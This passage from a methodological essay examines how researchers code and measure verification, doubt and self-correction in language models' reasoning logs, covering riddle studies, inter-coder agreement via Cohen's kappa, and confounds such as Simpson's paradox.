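If most verification failures resemble the parking lot, the models mainly need to get better at riddles, but if most resemble Tabasco, they could do better with the ideas they already have. The 2025 version names seven cases in the group that includes the parking lot and five in which the model had completed the reasoning, but it gives both lists as examples, so the counts don't show which kind is more common.

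### Whether people judge their own answers better

Mizumoto and colleagues argued in 2025 that people's sense of having found the answer is far more reliable than that of current models. They wrote that saying "I've got it" was typically a far better sign of a correct answer in their human data than in models. Elsewhere they treat the strength of such feelings as a key difference between people and language models.

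The study's human experiment can't show how often people think of the right answer and then reject it. The 126 participants submitted their answers online, and the researchers report their scores, the difficulty of each riddle and the split between high and low scorers. They describe no recordings of people thinking aloud, no confidence ratings and no count of "I've got it", so there is no record of the answers participants considered and dropped. People got 47% of the riddles wrong, but we don't know how many of those errors were verification failures, so there is no human rate to compare with the models'.

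The psychological literature doesn't settle the matter in people's favour either. The researchers acknowledge, citing work by Danek and Wiley, that people have false insights at a "non-negligible rate". They also cite Janet Metcalfe's 1986 article *Premonitions of insight predict impending error*. People's "aha" does usually accompany a correct solution, as Mizumoto and colleagues say, and it would be unsurprising if people did better than these four models. But part of any such advantage would only reflect that people solve more of the riddles. If people and models both announced success at random, people would be right after about 53% of their announcements and Claude after about 30%. For a fair comparison, people would need to think aloud on the same riddles, and researchers would need to apply the same labels to their transcripts. They could then measure how much an announcement raises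 the chance of a correct answer above the speaker's usual rate.

### From examples to a count

In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Mizumoto and colleagues called their search for correct candidates "informal" and offered the cases they found as a source of hypotheses. They were more assertive in the abstract of the January 2026 revision, where they wrote that models "sometimes" generated correct candidates without endorsing them, and interpreted this as weak metacognitive control rather than missing knowledge. The cases named in the 2025 version can't be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers name six among Claude's 140 wrong answers and six among Grok's 121, but indicate that they found others.

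A model can discard the right answer only after finding it. If it rarely finds the right answer, most of its errors will be on riddles where it had nothing to discard, so dividing its verification failures by its wrong answers will give a misleadingly low rate.

A better measure is how often the model endorsed the right answer on the riddles where it generated that answer. The following example uses invented scores for two models on 200 riddles and counts every correct final answer as one the model generated.

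| Invented model | Verification failures among wrong answers | Right answer generated, of all logs | Right answer endorsed, when generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 180 (11%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| B | 40 of 120 (33%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |

Judged by its wrong answers, model B looks three times as bad as model A. Yet B endorses the right answer more often when it has it, and its high share of verification failures comes from its success at finding answers. If $g$ is the share of riddles on which a model generates the right answer, and $e$ is the share of those on which it endorses it, then

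$$\frac{\text{verification failures}}{\text{wrong answers}} = \frac{g(1-e)}{1-ge}$$

If $e$ is 60% for two models, one that generates the right answer for 20% of the riddles has a failure rate of 9%, and one that generates it for 60% has a failure rate of 38%. The second model is no worse at judging its candidates, and it solves three times as many riddles.

The plan in the appendix to the 2025 version uses the better denominator. Mizumoto and colleagues define the rate of verification failure as the probability of a wrong final answer *given* that a correct candidate appeared. They also plan to record how many steps a model takes from its first correct candidate to its final answer. This would capture a problem they noticed especially in Grok, which sometimes worked out the answer and kept searching. The extra searching takes time and computing power even if the model returns to the right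 answer.

Endorsement rates are hard to compare across models because different models generate the right answer on different riddles. A model that generates it more often will probably do so on harder riddles too, including some where it produces the word without identifying the pun, which would lower its endorsement rate. Comparing the models only on riddles for which all of them generated the answer would remove that problem, but might leave few riddles. Endorsement rates should also be judged against the number of serious candidates in a typical log, since a model that picked at random from five would endorse the right one a fifth of the time.

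Such counts would also test the researchers' conclusion that models are held back less by missing knowledge than by poor self-evaluation and decision-making. For that to be true, the right answer has to appear in the logs for a large share of the riddles a model gets wrong. If the invented model A endorsed every correct answer it generated, it would still solve only 20% of the riddles. Model B would rise from 40% to 60%, so it loses a lot by rejecting correct answers. The named cases show that Claude and Grok sometimes rejected a correct answer they had generated, but they don't show whether either model is more like A or B.

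### Finding the right answer in a log

Counting verification failures requires first finding the right answer in the log. A literal search misses correct answers that the model phrased differently, and the effect could be large. For the human study, Mizumoto and colleagues included variants in the Japanese scripts and different inflections in their list of accepted answers. For the logs, they plan to tag each candidate and compare it with the accepted answers under rules written only for Japanese text. Such rules wouldn't match 寺 with "temple" in an English log or with the Japanese word in Roman letters.

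This would distort comparisons between models. Gemini wrote mostly in English and DeepSeek only in Japanese, so the method would find fewer verification failures in Gemini's logs even if both models passed over the right answer equally often.

A literal search can also overcount, so its result isn't a safe minimum. It counts "temple" even when the word only appears in a list of possible hiding places. It can also find an answer inside another word, as when *bara* ("rose"), a correct answer to riddle 29, appears in *barabara* ("in pieces"). Longer logs offer more chances for false matches, and DeepSeek averaged 52 lines per riddle. Searching each log for the answers to *other* riddles would give an estimate of how often false matches occur, since any hits would be accidental. The estimate would probably be low, because a riddle's topic makes its own answer more likely to come up than a random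 one. Tagging only the words proposed as answers would avoid most false matches, but a coder would have to judge what counts as a proposal.

The scoring of final answers has a similar weakness. In the main test, a response passed if it contained an accepted answer, even if the model ignored the instruction to write only the answer. A response that mentioned the right answer but chose another could therefore pass, which would hide a verification failure.

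### Who coded the logs, and what kind of logs they were

The readings of impasse, feeling and insight all depend on human judgement. In the 2025 version, Mizumoto and colleagues state that they had not pre-registered a comprehensive coding scheme or measured agreement between coders, so the label "feeling of error" so far rests on one team's reading of certain phrases. In later work, they plan to have two people code at least a fifth of the riddles and to aim for a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of at least 0.70.

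Outsiders would have trouble repeating the reading. The researchers put their outputs and code in a public repository, but to keep the riddles out of training data, they at first released 159 of the 201 only as hashes, scrambled codes that can't be turned back into text. Without knowing the riddle, a second coder can hardly decide whether Claude should have recognised an answer. The tabasco and parking riddles are among the 42 that were readable from the start.

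How the models came to write these texts also matters. DeepSeek-R1 has open weights and shows its raw log, but Anthropic returned summaries for Claude 4 models. The 2025 version doesn't say whether the Claude logs were raw, summarised, or written in response to a prompt for the reasoning. At forty-six lines per riddle, with "Oh! Oh!" and repeated changes of mind, they don't look much like summaries. A prompt could have produced them, though not the one used in the main test, which forbade explanations. One of Gemini's texts is also consistent with prompting. After its final answer, Gemini added a new passage in Japanese labelled "hidden thought log", which is odd for text written before an answer but less odd for a visible response.

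If some of the texts were responses to such a prompt, the model may already have worked on the riddle in a log that the researchers never saw. "Wait! I've got it!" could then be part of a retelling, and the candidates might not appear in the order in which the model reached them. The verification failures would still be present in the text, since the right answer would still appear there without being endorsed. But the readings of how a candidate first struck the model would lose most of their support. This problem is least likely to affect DeepSeek's logs, provided the researchers used its native output.

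All four models date from 2025. Mizumoto and colleagues are developing a harder set of riddles, on which they want GPT-5 to score no more than 33%. Newer models may pass over correct answers more or less often than these four did. A model that finds many more correct answers also has many more that it could pass over.

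## How coding schemes are built and how well coders agree

The riddle study's readings rely on one team's judgement, but other researchers have had two people apply the same labels separately and published how well the two agreed. This requires a coding scheme, which is a set of labels with rules for applying them to passages of a log. With a good scheme, someone who did not help make it can label the same logs and get roughly the same counts.

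### From a pile of logs to a set of labels

Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, applied the whole procedure to five open models. Each model wrote code for 230 Python tasks, which gave 1,150 logs. The researchers started with 145 tasks (725 logs), sampled at random from each of six levels, ranging from standalone functions to functions that need other files in the same project. They chose the sample size for 95% confidence and a five-point margin of error, which is sensible for estimating a percentage but doesn't guarantee that every kind of passage turns up. One label, for checks of coding style, emerged only from the logs set aside for later.

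Sampling also limits what the counts can show. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning styles using up to two correct and two incorrect responses for each type of logic problem. This tests the labels on both successes and failures, but it can't show how often a model reasons in a given style, because the researchers chose the mix of correct and incorrect responses.

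Next, someone has to divide the logs into units. The snail log has seven sentences, and "Hmm, wait" is one of them. If the unit is a paragraph, the whole log is one unit and the doubt gets no label of its own. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that the line breaks in DeepSeek-R1's logs don't consistently separate steps, so coders can't rely on them to set the units. Halim and colleagues let their coders label a sentence, a paragraph or a longer section, whichever fitted. Flexible units follow the text better, but two coders can then disagree about where a passage begins as well as how to label it.

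The coders now read without a list of labels and write a short description next to each passage, which is called open coding. For "It can't slip back once it's at the top", one might write "notices a missed condition" and another "objects to day 6". They then merge descriptions that seem to mean the same thing. If they merge both of these into "reflection", nobody can later count objections to candidates without going back to the logs. Halim and colleagues' two coders, each with more than five years of programming experience, repeatedly regrouped their descriptions and reread the logs, and an arbitrator helped them settle disagreements. They ended up with 15 actions in four phases, from gathering requirements to reflection.

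Each label needs a definition, examples and a rule for borderline cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, drafted a guidebook, had two team members code five logs with it, and revised the parts that proved unclear. A typical difficulty was a sentence that plans how to carry out a check, since it is both planning and part of verifying. To handle such cases, they first labeled each paragraph by what it mainly does, then labeled each sentence inside it.

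To test the scheme, two people have to apply it independently. Halim and colleagues' coders did this on the remaining 425 logs and put anything that fitted no label into a category called "Pending". The researchers calculated agreement before the arbitrator settled the conflicts. This order matters because agreement after discussion is close to perfect by design. But the same two people had built the scheme by arguing over 725 logs, so their agreement reflects shared habits as well as written rules. Having a newcomer code the logs using only the rules would be a harder test.

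Hand-coding is slow, so many teams give the rules to a language model, compare its labels with people's on a sample, and let it code the rest. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to split 3,376 logs into segments and label them. Their prompt defined eight actions and included examples, instructions on where to draw boundaries, and priority rules for ambiguous passages.

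### Where the labels come from

Marjanović and colleagues derived their labels mainly from reading DeepSeek-R1's logs. In their scheme, the model restates the problem, then breaks it down and reaches an interim answer (the "bloom cycle"). It goes back over its assumptions in any number of "reconstruction cycles", then commits to a final answer. In one log, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model gets a total of 3 bolts in the first cycle, then rechecks the meaning of "half that much" three times and gets 3 each time. Marjanović and colleagues call such repeated reconsideration "rumination". In a harder problem, about seating eight people at a round table, the model reaches the correct answer of 720 early, then also gets 240 and 480, and is still comparing methods in its twentieth cycle.

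This scheme suits the study of self-evaluation because an interim answer is usually a candidate answer, so the cycles show how often the model returns to a candidate it already has. Marjanović and colleagues found that the model often re-examines a point just after expressing confidence in it, and they take this as a sign that the written confidence does not reflect faithful monitoring. They also measured repetition without coders, by counting how many five-word sequences recur in a log.

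GPT-4o coded 400 logs, 100 for each of four tasks, using the researchers' rules and hand-labelled examples. The researchers then inspected the results. Inspection is a weaker check than independent coding, because a person who sees a plausible label will tend to accept it. In describing the labelling, the researchers give no agreement figure. The cycle may be specific to certain models. When the team later looked at two others, they found that Qwen3's process was similar but gpt-oss's was very different.

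Li and colleagues took their labels from mathematics education instead. In the 1980s, Alan Schoenfeld studied hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems, and divided their work into episodes: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. Li and colleagues added Monitor for hesitations such as "But wait, hold on". They applied the seven labels to 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's answers to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test.

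An imported scheme has the advantage that nobody designed it to fit the logs, and its labels could be used to compare models with people. Li and colleagues also say the order of the labels aligns strongly with human behaviour, citing as one example that Implement often follows Plan. But they give no figures for students to compare with the model's, and any readable solution would carry out a plan after stating it.

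After a Monitor sentence, the next sentence was Verify only 15% of the time, although Verify made up about 20% of the sentences in their test data. So a written hesitation did not make an immediate check more likely than usual. The check may still have come a few sentences later, since the model often reread the question first. But a coder who treats "wait" as the start of a check will often be wrong about the next sentence.

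Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, let a model propose the labels. They worried that researchers who fix the labels in advance will find their own theories and overlook the unexpected. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B reads two logs on the same question, written by two different models, and describes how they differ. The researchers replace the models' names with code names such as "Omelet" so that it can't draw on what it knows about them.
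2. It marks those features in other logs, which turns each log into a list of numbers.
3. A simple statistical classifier learns to predict from the numbers which model wrote a log.
4. When the classifier gets a log wrong, Llama compares that pair and proposes more features. The process stops when 20 rounds in a row bring no change, or at a fixed limit.

Chen and colleagues applied this procedure to 24,444 logs from 12 models. When two models differed clearly in size, base model or specialisation, the classifier identified which one had written a log 80 to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The procedure also found behaviour that few researchers would have listed in advance. For example, Phi-4-reasoning-plus spends many steps checking that its answer has the required format. Under Schoenfeld's labels, these sentences could count as Verify, even though the model isn't checking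 whether the answer is right.

The method keeps only features that separate two models, which is a weakness for studying self-evaluation. If doubt about candidate answers appears equally often in both models' logs, it doesn't help the classifier and may never become a label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their features can be incomplete and that they haven't explored how much the results depend on using Llama as the coder, though five runs with different random seeds produced similar features. Accuracy at identifying models also doesn't show that the labels describe the passages correctly. If Llama labeled logs "circular reasoning" just because they were long, the label would still help identify a model that writes long logs.

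### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of passages to which two coders give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 passages as verification, and 5 of these are the same passages:

| | Second coder: verification | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: verification | 5 | 5 | 10 |
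| First coder: other | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 passages, or 90%. Yet each coder's verification label has only an even chance of matching the other's. Most of the agreement comes from passages that neither found interesting. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. $p_e$ is the agreement the coders would reach if each used the labels as often as they actually did, but at random. In the example, both would say "verification" by chance in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and "other" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and

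$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

The two coders agreed on 90 of the 100 passages. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so they achieved 8 of the remaining 18 points, a kappa of about 0.44. If the second coder had never used the verification label, they would still have agreed on 90 passages, but kappa would have been 0.

Kappa depends on how common a label is. If the two coders had each marked 50 passages and shared 45, they would again have agreed on 90 of the 100, but kappa would have been 0.80. The same number of disagreements therefore lowers kappa more when the label is rare, as the label for objections to a specific candidate may well be. Ranking schemes by their kappas is therefore risky.

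Kappa also doesn't show whether one coder uses a label more often than the other. In the example, both coders label 10% of the passages as verification, so their counts match even though they often pick different passages. Their labels may be good enough for estimating how often a model checks its work, but they would be a poor basis for choosing which passages to delete in an experiment.

### What people agree about

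Here are the published figures, with the comparison behind each one:

| Study | Who was compared | What they labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halim and colleagues | The two people who had built the scheme | Actions in 425 code-generation logs | 0.71 |
| Yin and colleagues | People and model coders | Eight actions in a random sample of coding logs | 0.82 |
| Li and colleagues | Human labels and GPT-4.1 | Seven episodes, by sentence, in maths logs | 0.76 |
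| Ozeki and colleagues, thinking model | Two people | Overall style of 34 logs | 0.29, or 0.48 when rebuilt from explicit signals |
| Ozeki and colleagues, non-thinking model | Two people | Overall style of 34 written explanations | 0.15, or 0.19 when rebuilt |

The low figures come from Ozeki and colleagues' study of style, in which two people classified each text as Formal (based on logical structure), Everyday (based on ordinary interpretation), Mixed or Undetermined. The texts came from two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that writes a thought log and one that was prompted to explain its reasoning.

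One of the problems was whether "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". Textbook logic accepts this step, but most people would not. The non-thinking model wrote that burning plastic is harmful and that the first sentence doesn't mention it. It also wrote that "P" implies "P or Q" in logic, but did not rely on it. One coder labelled the text Everyday and the other Mixed. Both had presumably seen the remark about logic, but they disagreed on whether one remark was enough to make the whole text Mixed. The labels did not specify a threshold.

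Ozeki and colleagues suspected that this was the general problem. Their coders had also recorded whether each text *explicitly* contained logical expressions, appeals to ordinary interpretation, or statements of uncertainty. To test their suspicion, the researchers used these yes-or-no answers to rebuild the labels mechanically. Texts with only logical signals were labelled Formal, those with only everyday signals Everyday, and those with both Conflict. Kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for the thinking model but hardly changed for the non-thinking model. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the thinking model's logs contain clear signals which people combine differently, while the other model's texts are themselves vague. The explanation is plausible, but with 34 texts per model, each kappa has a margin of error of at least 0.2 either way, so the rise needs to be repeated on a larger sample.

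Actions are easier to code than style because the evidence for them is usually in the passage itself. Any coder would recognise "0.20 times 20 is 4" as a calculation, whereas judging style requires reading the whole text and deciding how to weigh its parts. Doubt falls between the two in difficulty. Coders can easily recognise "But wait, hold on" as a hesitation, but the object of the doubt is often unstated, so they have to infer from the surrounding sentences whether the model doubts a candidate answer.

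These studies differ in texts, units and training, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.29 can't all be due to what the coders had to judge. A comparison within one study is cleaner. Li and colleagues published a table comparing GPT-4.1's labels with the human ones, which lets us calculate a separate kappa for each label. Verify, the label that matters most for self-evaluation, has the lowest kappa at 0.69. The others are 0.71 for Analyze, 0.73 for Explore, 0.75 for Monitor, 0.80 for Plan, 0.83 for Implement and 0.92 for Read.

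In the snail log, for example, "After 4 nights it sits at 8 m" is a calculation, but it is also part of checking day 6. Coders can't tell from the sentence alone whether to label it Implement or Verify, because the labels differ in the purpose of the calculation. A guidebook could include a rule, such as labelling every calculation after an objection as Verify. Coders would then agree more, but their labels would rest on an assumption, made in advance, that the model calculates in order to check.

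### A model as the second coder

GPT-4.1 tended to overuse the Verify label, which its overall kappa of 0.76 does not show. In Li and colleagues' test data, people labeled about 20% of the sentences Verify and GPT-4.1 labeled about 28%. It found nine in ten of the sentences that people had labeled Verify, but more than a third of its own Verify labels fell on sentences that people had labeled something else, usually Analyze or Implement. A researcher who relied on GPT-4.1 would conclude that DeepSeek-R1 uses 40% more of its sentences for checking than people had found.

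The paper also doesn't explain why GPT-4.1, given the same guidebook and examples, matched the human labels on 68% of all the annotated sentences but on 80.5% of the test portion, which was used to calculate the kappa. If 68% is more typical, the agreement is considerably weaker than a kappa of 0.76.

Yin and colleagues' kappa of 0.82, from October 2026, is the highest of the group. Two people independently re-coded a random sample, and the researchers compared their labels with the models'. Their description of the check omits the sample size and the agreement between the two people. A kappa of 0.82 between models and people is impressive if people agree with each other at 0.80, but less so if they agree at 0.95.

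Even a perfect kappa wouldn't show that the labels are right. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if coders applied their labels at random, but not for agreement that arises because both make the same mistake for the same reason. People and language models have reasons to make the same mistakes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20 of 100 passages contain the words "let me verify", but no verification follows in 10 of them. Two coders who go by the words will mark the same 20 passages as verification. Their kappa will be 1, and half of those labels will be wrong. In the riddle study, Gemini's log described a lookup that Gemini had no means of making, and a person and a model could easily both code it as a check.

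The usual ways of preparing a model coder make it more likely to share human coders' mistakes. The model has already learned phrases like "let me double-check" from people's writing, and it is then given the researchers' own definitions and examples. These raise agreement considerably. On Li and colleagues' paragraphs, the guidebook alone took GPT-4.1 from 44% to 74%. A guidebook is meant to do this, but it also teaches the model the team's misreadings. Yin and colleagues' study has a further overlap, because one of its two coders, DeepSeek-V3.2, comes from the same company as DeepSeek-R1, whose logs it coded. Researchers could test for shared mistakes by planting passages whose correct label they know, such as a "let me double-check" with no check after it, and seeing whether people and models both mislabel them.

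### Eighty readers and an answer key

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how much readers' agreement with each other can differ from their accuracy. The readers had to identify causes rather than assign labels. They saw a log up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick the one whose removal would have made the model write something different in place of the target. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of what the model would have written instead.

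Levy and colleagues used the models themselves to produce the answer key. They collected 30 logs of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving 15 simple maths problems. To test whether one sentence had influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest of the text before the later one, and had the model write the later one again. The models always chose the most probable token, so any change could only come from the deletion, not random sampling. Another language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the rating was 2 or lower and as no influence if it was 8 or higher, and they left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with all of them.

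Each of the 80 readers, all native English speakers with a degree, answered 50 questions. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader got 48%. Neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question made a detectable difference. Readers did much better on DeepSeek-R1's logs (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%), where they did worse than guessing. Their expectations seem to have led them away from the right sentence on Qwen3's logs.

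Agreement among readers did not reliably mean they were right. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same sentence. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these majority choices as 42%, but its main text gives 40%. The 40% figure must be closer, because it equals 10 of the 25 questions, while 42% of 25 is not a whole number.

One question concerns a doubt DeepSeek-R1 wrote while solving a price problem. A customer buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model calculates a total of $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most readers attributed the doubt to an earlier line calculating the reduced price of $3, a step a person might want to check. According to the answer key, the influential sentence was "Okay, let's see", at the start of the log. Without it, the model continued with "Therefore, the total cost should be…" instead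 of the doubt. Perhaps a chatty opening makes chatty hesitations more likely later, whatever the model calculates in between.

But the key defines influence narrowly. Because the model always takes the most probable token, a tiny change can flip the result. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that "Wait" has a probability of 51% and "Therefore" 49%. A deletion that moves two points from "Wait" to "Therefore" changes the sentence and counts as an influence, but one that cuts "Wait" from 95% to 55% leaves the sentence unchanged and doesn't count. "Okay, let's see" might have counted only because the probabilities were so close that almost any change could have flipped the result. Sampling repeatedly with and without that sentence would show how much difference it makes.

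The key also misses information that appears in more than one place. In another question, the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters", which repeats a fact from the problem and from the second sentence of the log. Deleting that second sentence changes nothing, because the fact is still in the problem. The key gives "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" as the correct answer, so a reader who picked the sentence that states the distance scores zero despite understanding where the information appears.

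The method could not detect some other influences. The researchers could not test the sentence directly before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence tends to write the same one again. They deleted one sentence at a time, so if two sentences can substitute for each other, both appear to have no influence. They also compared only the next sentence, so a model that digressed briefly and then did the same calculation would count as changed.

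The readers had to predict a model's exact next move, which is harder than following its argument, so 29% is too harsh a measure of how well people understand logs in general. These objections don't overturn Levy and colleagues' broader conclusion that readers should investigate logs and not take them at face value. Even with an imperfect key, dozens of people can settle on the same causal explanation when a direct test doesn't support it.

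Coding schemes are more vulnerable to error when their labels include what caused a passage as well as what it says. A coder can correctly mark "Wait, is that right?" as a hesitation, whatever produced it. Marking it as a *reaction to the $3 calculation* makes the same causal guess that most readers made. A second coder would probably agree with that label, even though the deletion test found no such link.

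## Whether written checks and changes of mind go with correct answers

Once thousands of logs are labelled, researchers can test whether a model is more likely to answer correctly when it checks its work or changes its mind. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did this with more than a million logs. They trained three small open models by reinforcement learning and saved copies of each during training. Most of the logs come from the smallest, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. It worked on 130 cryptic crossword clues, 500 maths problems and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free one car. Each of its 20 saved copies tried every item eight times at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

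The researchers counted reasoning shifts, points where the model abandons its first strategy for a clearly different one. They used GPT-4o to label whether each log contained a shift. A log qualified only if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a change of plan, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. The snail log would probably qualify, because after "Hmm, wait" the model stops dividing and works out the snail's position day by day. It would not qualify if the model had continued with the same division after "wait".

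Shifts appeared in 6.3% of all logs and in 7.6% of the smallest model's logs. The smallest model answered correctly in 2.6% of its logs with a shift and 16.4% of those without one.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 on the maths problems, but they report two very different rates of shifts for it, at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table. Both are low for a model that Marjanović and colleagues found repeatedly goes back over its answers. Evidently, this definition of a shift excludes most of what readers would call second thoughts in its logs.

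### A stricter test for "aha"

DeepSeek's developers had drawn attention to logs in which R1 seemed to have a sudden insight partway through. To look for such moments, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro set three conditions for a problem $q$ and a saved copy $k$ of the model:

1. Every earlier copy $i$ nearly always failed on the problem: $P_i(\text{correct} \mid q) < \delta_1$.
2. Every earlier copy rarely shifted on it: $P_i(\text{shift} \mid q) < \delta_2$.
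3. Copy $k$ does better when it shifts than it does overall: $P_k(\text{correct} \mid q, \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct} \mid q) > \delta_3$.

The thresholds $\delta$ set how strict the test is. The researchers found that about 1.8% of samples passed, but only about 0.1% did at the highest temperature.

Part of this rarity comes from the test's conditions, which rule out an "aha" on any problem that an earlier copy solved reasonably often or on which the model has often changed course. The test finds breakthroughs during training, but it would miss a model that regularly corrects its answers by changing course, which is what most people who read logs want to know about.

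### How hard problems distort the count

The gap between 2.6% and 16.4% looks like strong evidence that changing course does harm. But a model may change course mostly on problems that it was going to get wrong anyway. Here is an invented example in which a model tries an easy problem 100 times and a hard one 100 times:

| | Correct, with a written check | Correct, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
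| Hard problem | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Both together | 43 of 100 (43%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

On each problem, the logs with a check do better. Put together, they do worse by 33 points, because most of the checks occur on the hard problem. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In symbols, the accuracy of logs with a check is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{check}) = \sum_q P(\text{correct} \mid \text{check}, q)\, P(q \mid \text{check})$$

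and the last term, the mix of problems, is different for logs without a check.

The mix of tasks similarly affects the figures for the smallest Qwen model. It shifted in 14.3% of its Rush Hour logs, but in only 2.6% of its maths logs and 1.2% of its crossword logs. About 83% of its logs with shifts therefore come from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, whether it shifted or not. If the logs without shifts had contained the same mix of tasks, their accuracy would have been about 5% instead of 16.4%, and the gap between the two groups would have been under 3 points instead of 14.

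Whether shifts go with correct answers also depends on the task. On crosswords, the model was right in 20.1% of logs with a shift and 9.6% of those without. In maths, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%.

Problems within a task also differ in difficulty, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted a regression that gives each problem its own baseline, in effect comparing logs of the same problem. In maths, the drop in accuracy associated with shifting shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3. On crosswords, the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

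The remaining 8 points in maths may not mean that changing course does harm. Suppose a model tries the same problem twice. The first time, its approach works and it has no reason to change. The second time, it gets stuck and tries something else. The second attempt is less likely to succeed, but it might have had no chance if the model had carried on as before. To find out whether changing course helps, one would have to compare attempts where the model got stuck and changed course with those where it got stuck and didn't. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts symptoms of unstable inference, which fits their data. They also call shifts "generally harmful to accuracy", but they would need to compare stuck attempts in this way to support that claim.

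One of the paper's own experiments suggests that reconsidering can help. The model answered, then ran again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. Its accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right ones became wrong. On crosswords the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Some of the improvement may come from having a second try, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reconsidering makes a model's answers worse.

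### Doubts and self-corrections

A shift is a large change. Smaller ones, such as correcting a single step, can show a different pattern. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with seven ordinary ones, all open and with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six benchmarks in maths, logic and general knowledge, three of which included images. GPT-4o marked each of 15,282 responses for the presence or absence of nine behaviours. For each behaviour $b$, the researchers calculated what they call its lift:

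$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b)$$

They also ran a version that controls for difficulty. Small Qwen3 models, one that reasons and one that doesn't, each answered 250 maths problems eight times, and the researchers compared responses to the same problem. The table gives both sets of results for the text-only models, in percentage points:

| Behaviour | Lift, all responses | Same problem, reasoning model | Same problem, ordinary model |
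|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Correcting an earlier step | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

For the reasoning model, expressing doubt no longer goes with lower accuracy, and the advantage associated with self-correction more than doubles. The columns differ in more than problem difficulty, since the first covers eight models and three benchmarks. Still, the figures are what we would expect if models expressed doubt mostly on problems they found hard.

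Nyandwi and colleagues' main concern is that training seems to encourage doubt, self-correction and considering alternatives more than the behaviours with the highest lift. Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25 to 85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4 to 28% for ordinary models. They also corrected themselves and considered alternatives far more often. The concern fairly describes the pooled figures, but if doubt has no bearing on accuracy among responses to the same problem, expressing it more often does little harm beyond taking more time.

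The top figure in the table needs particular caution. Text-only responses that GPT-4o marked as having fitting confidence were right 99.6% of the time, and the others 20%. A model whose confidence fits its reasoning should still be wrong fairly often when it says it is unsure. The figure is probably so high because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, which would tend to make it label the model overconfident when the answer was wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the label rarely appears on lucky guesses, so it can't just mean "correct". However, GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, again with the correct answer in front of it.

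This knowledge could also inflate the lift of self-correction, since a revision that leads to the right answer looks more like a correction than one that leads away from it. Still, the study offers something close to the comparison missing from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's. Among 4,778 responses in which GPT-4o had found at least one flaw in the reasoning, those with a self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without. The responses come from different problems, so difficulty may play a part here too, but self-correction plausibly matters most when the reasoning contains a wrong step.

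To test whether doubt itself affects the answer, the researchers told a small Qwen3 reasoning model to express doubt at every step. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on one set of maths problems and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another. Doubt written on instruction is a poor substitute for doubt that a model writes when something looks wrong, because it accompanies sound and faulty steps alike. The experiment is therefore better evidence that asking models to hedge lowers accuracy than that unprompted doubt does.

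### Checks after the answer

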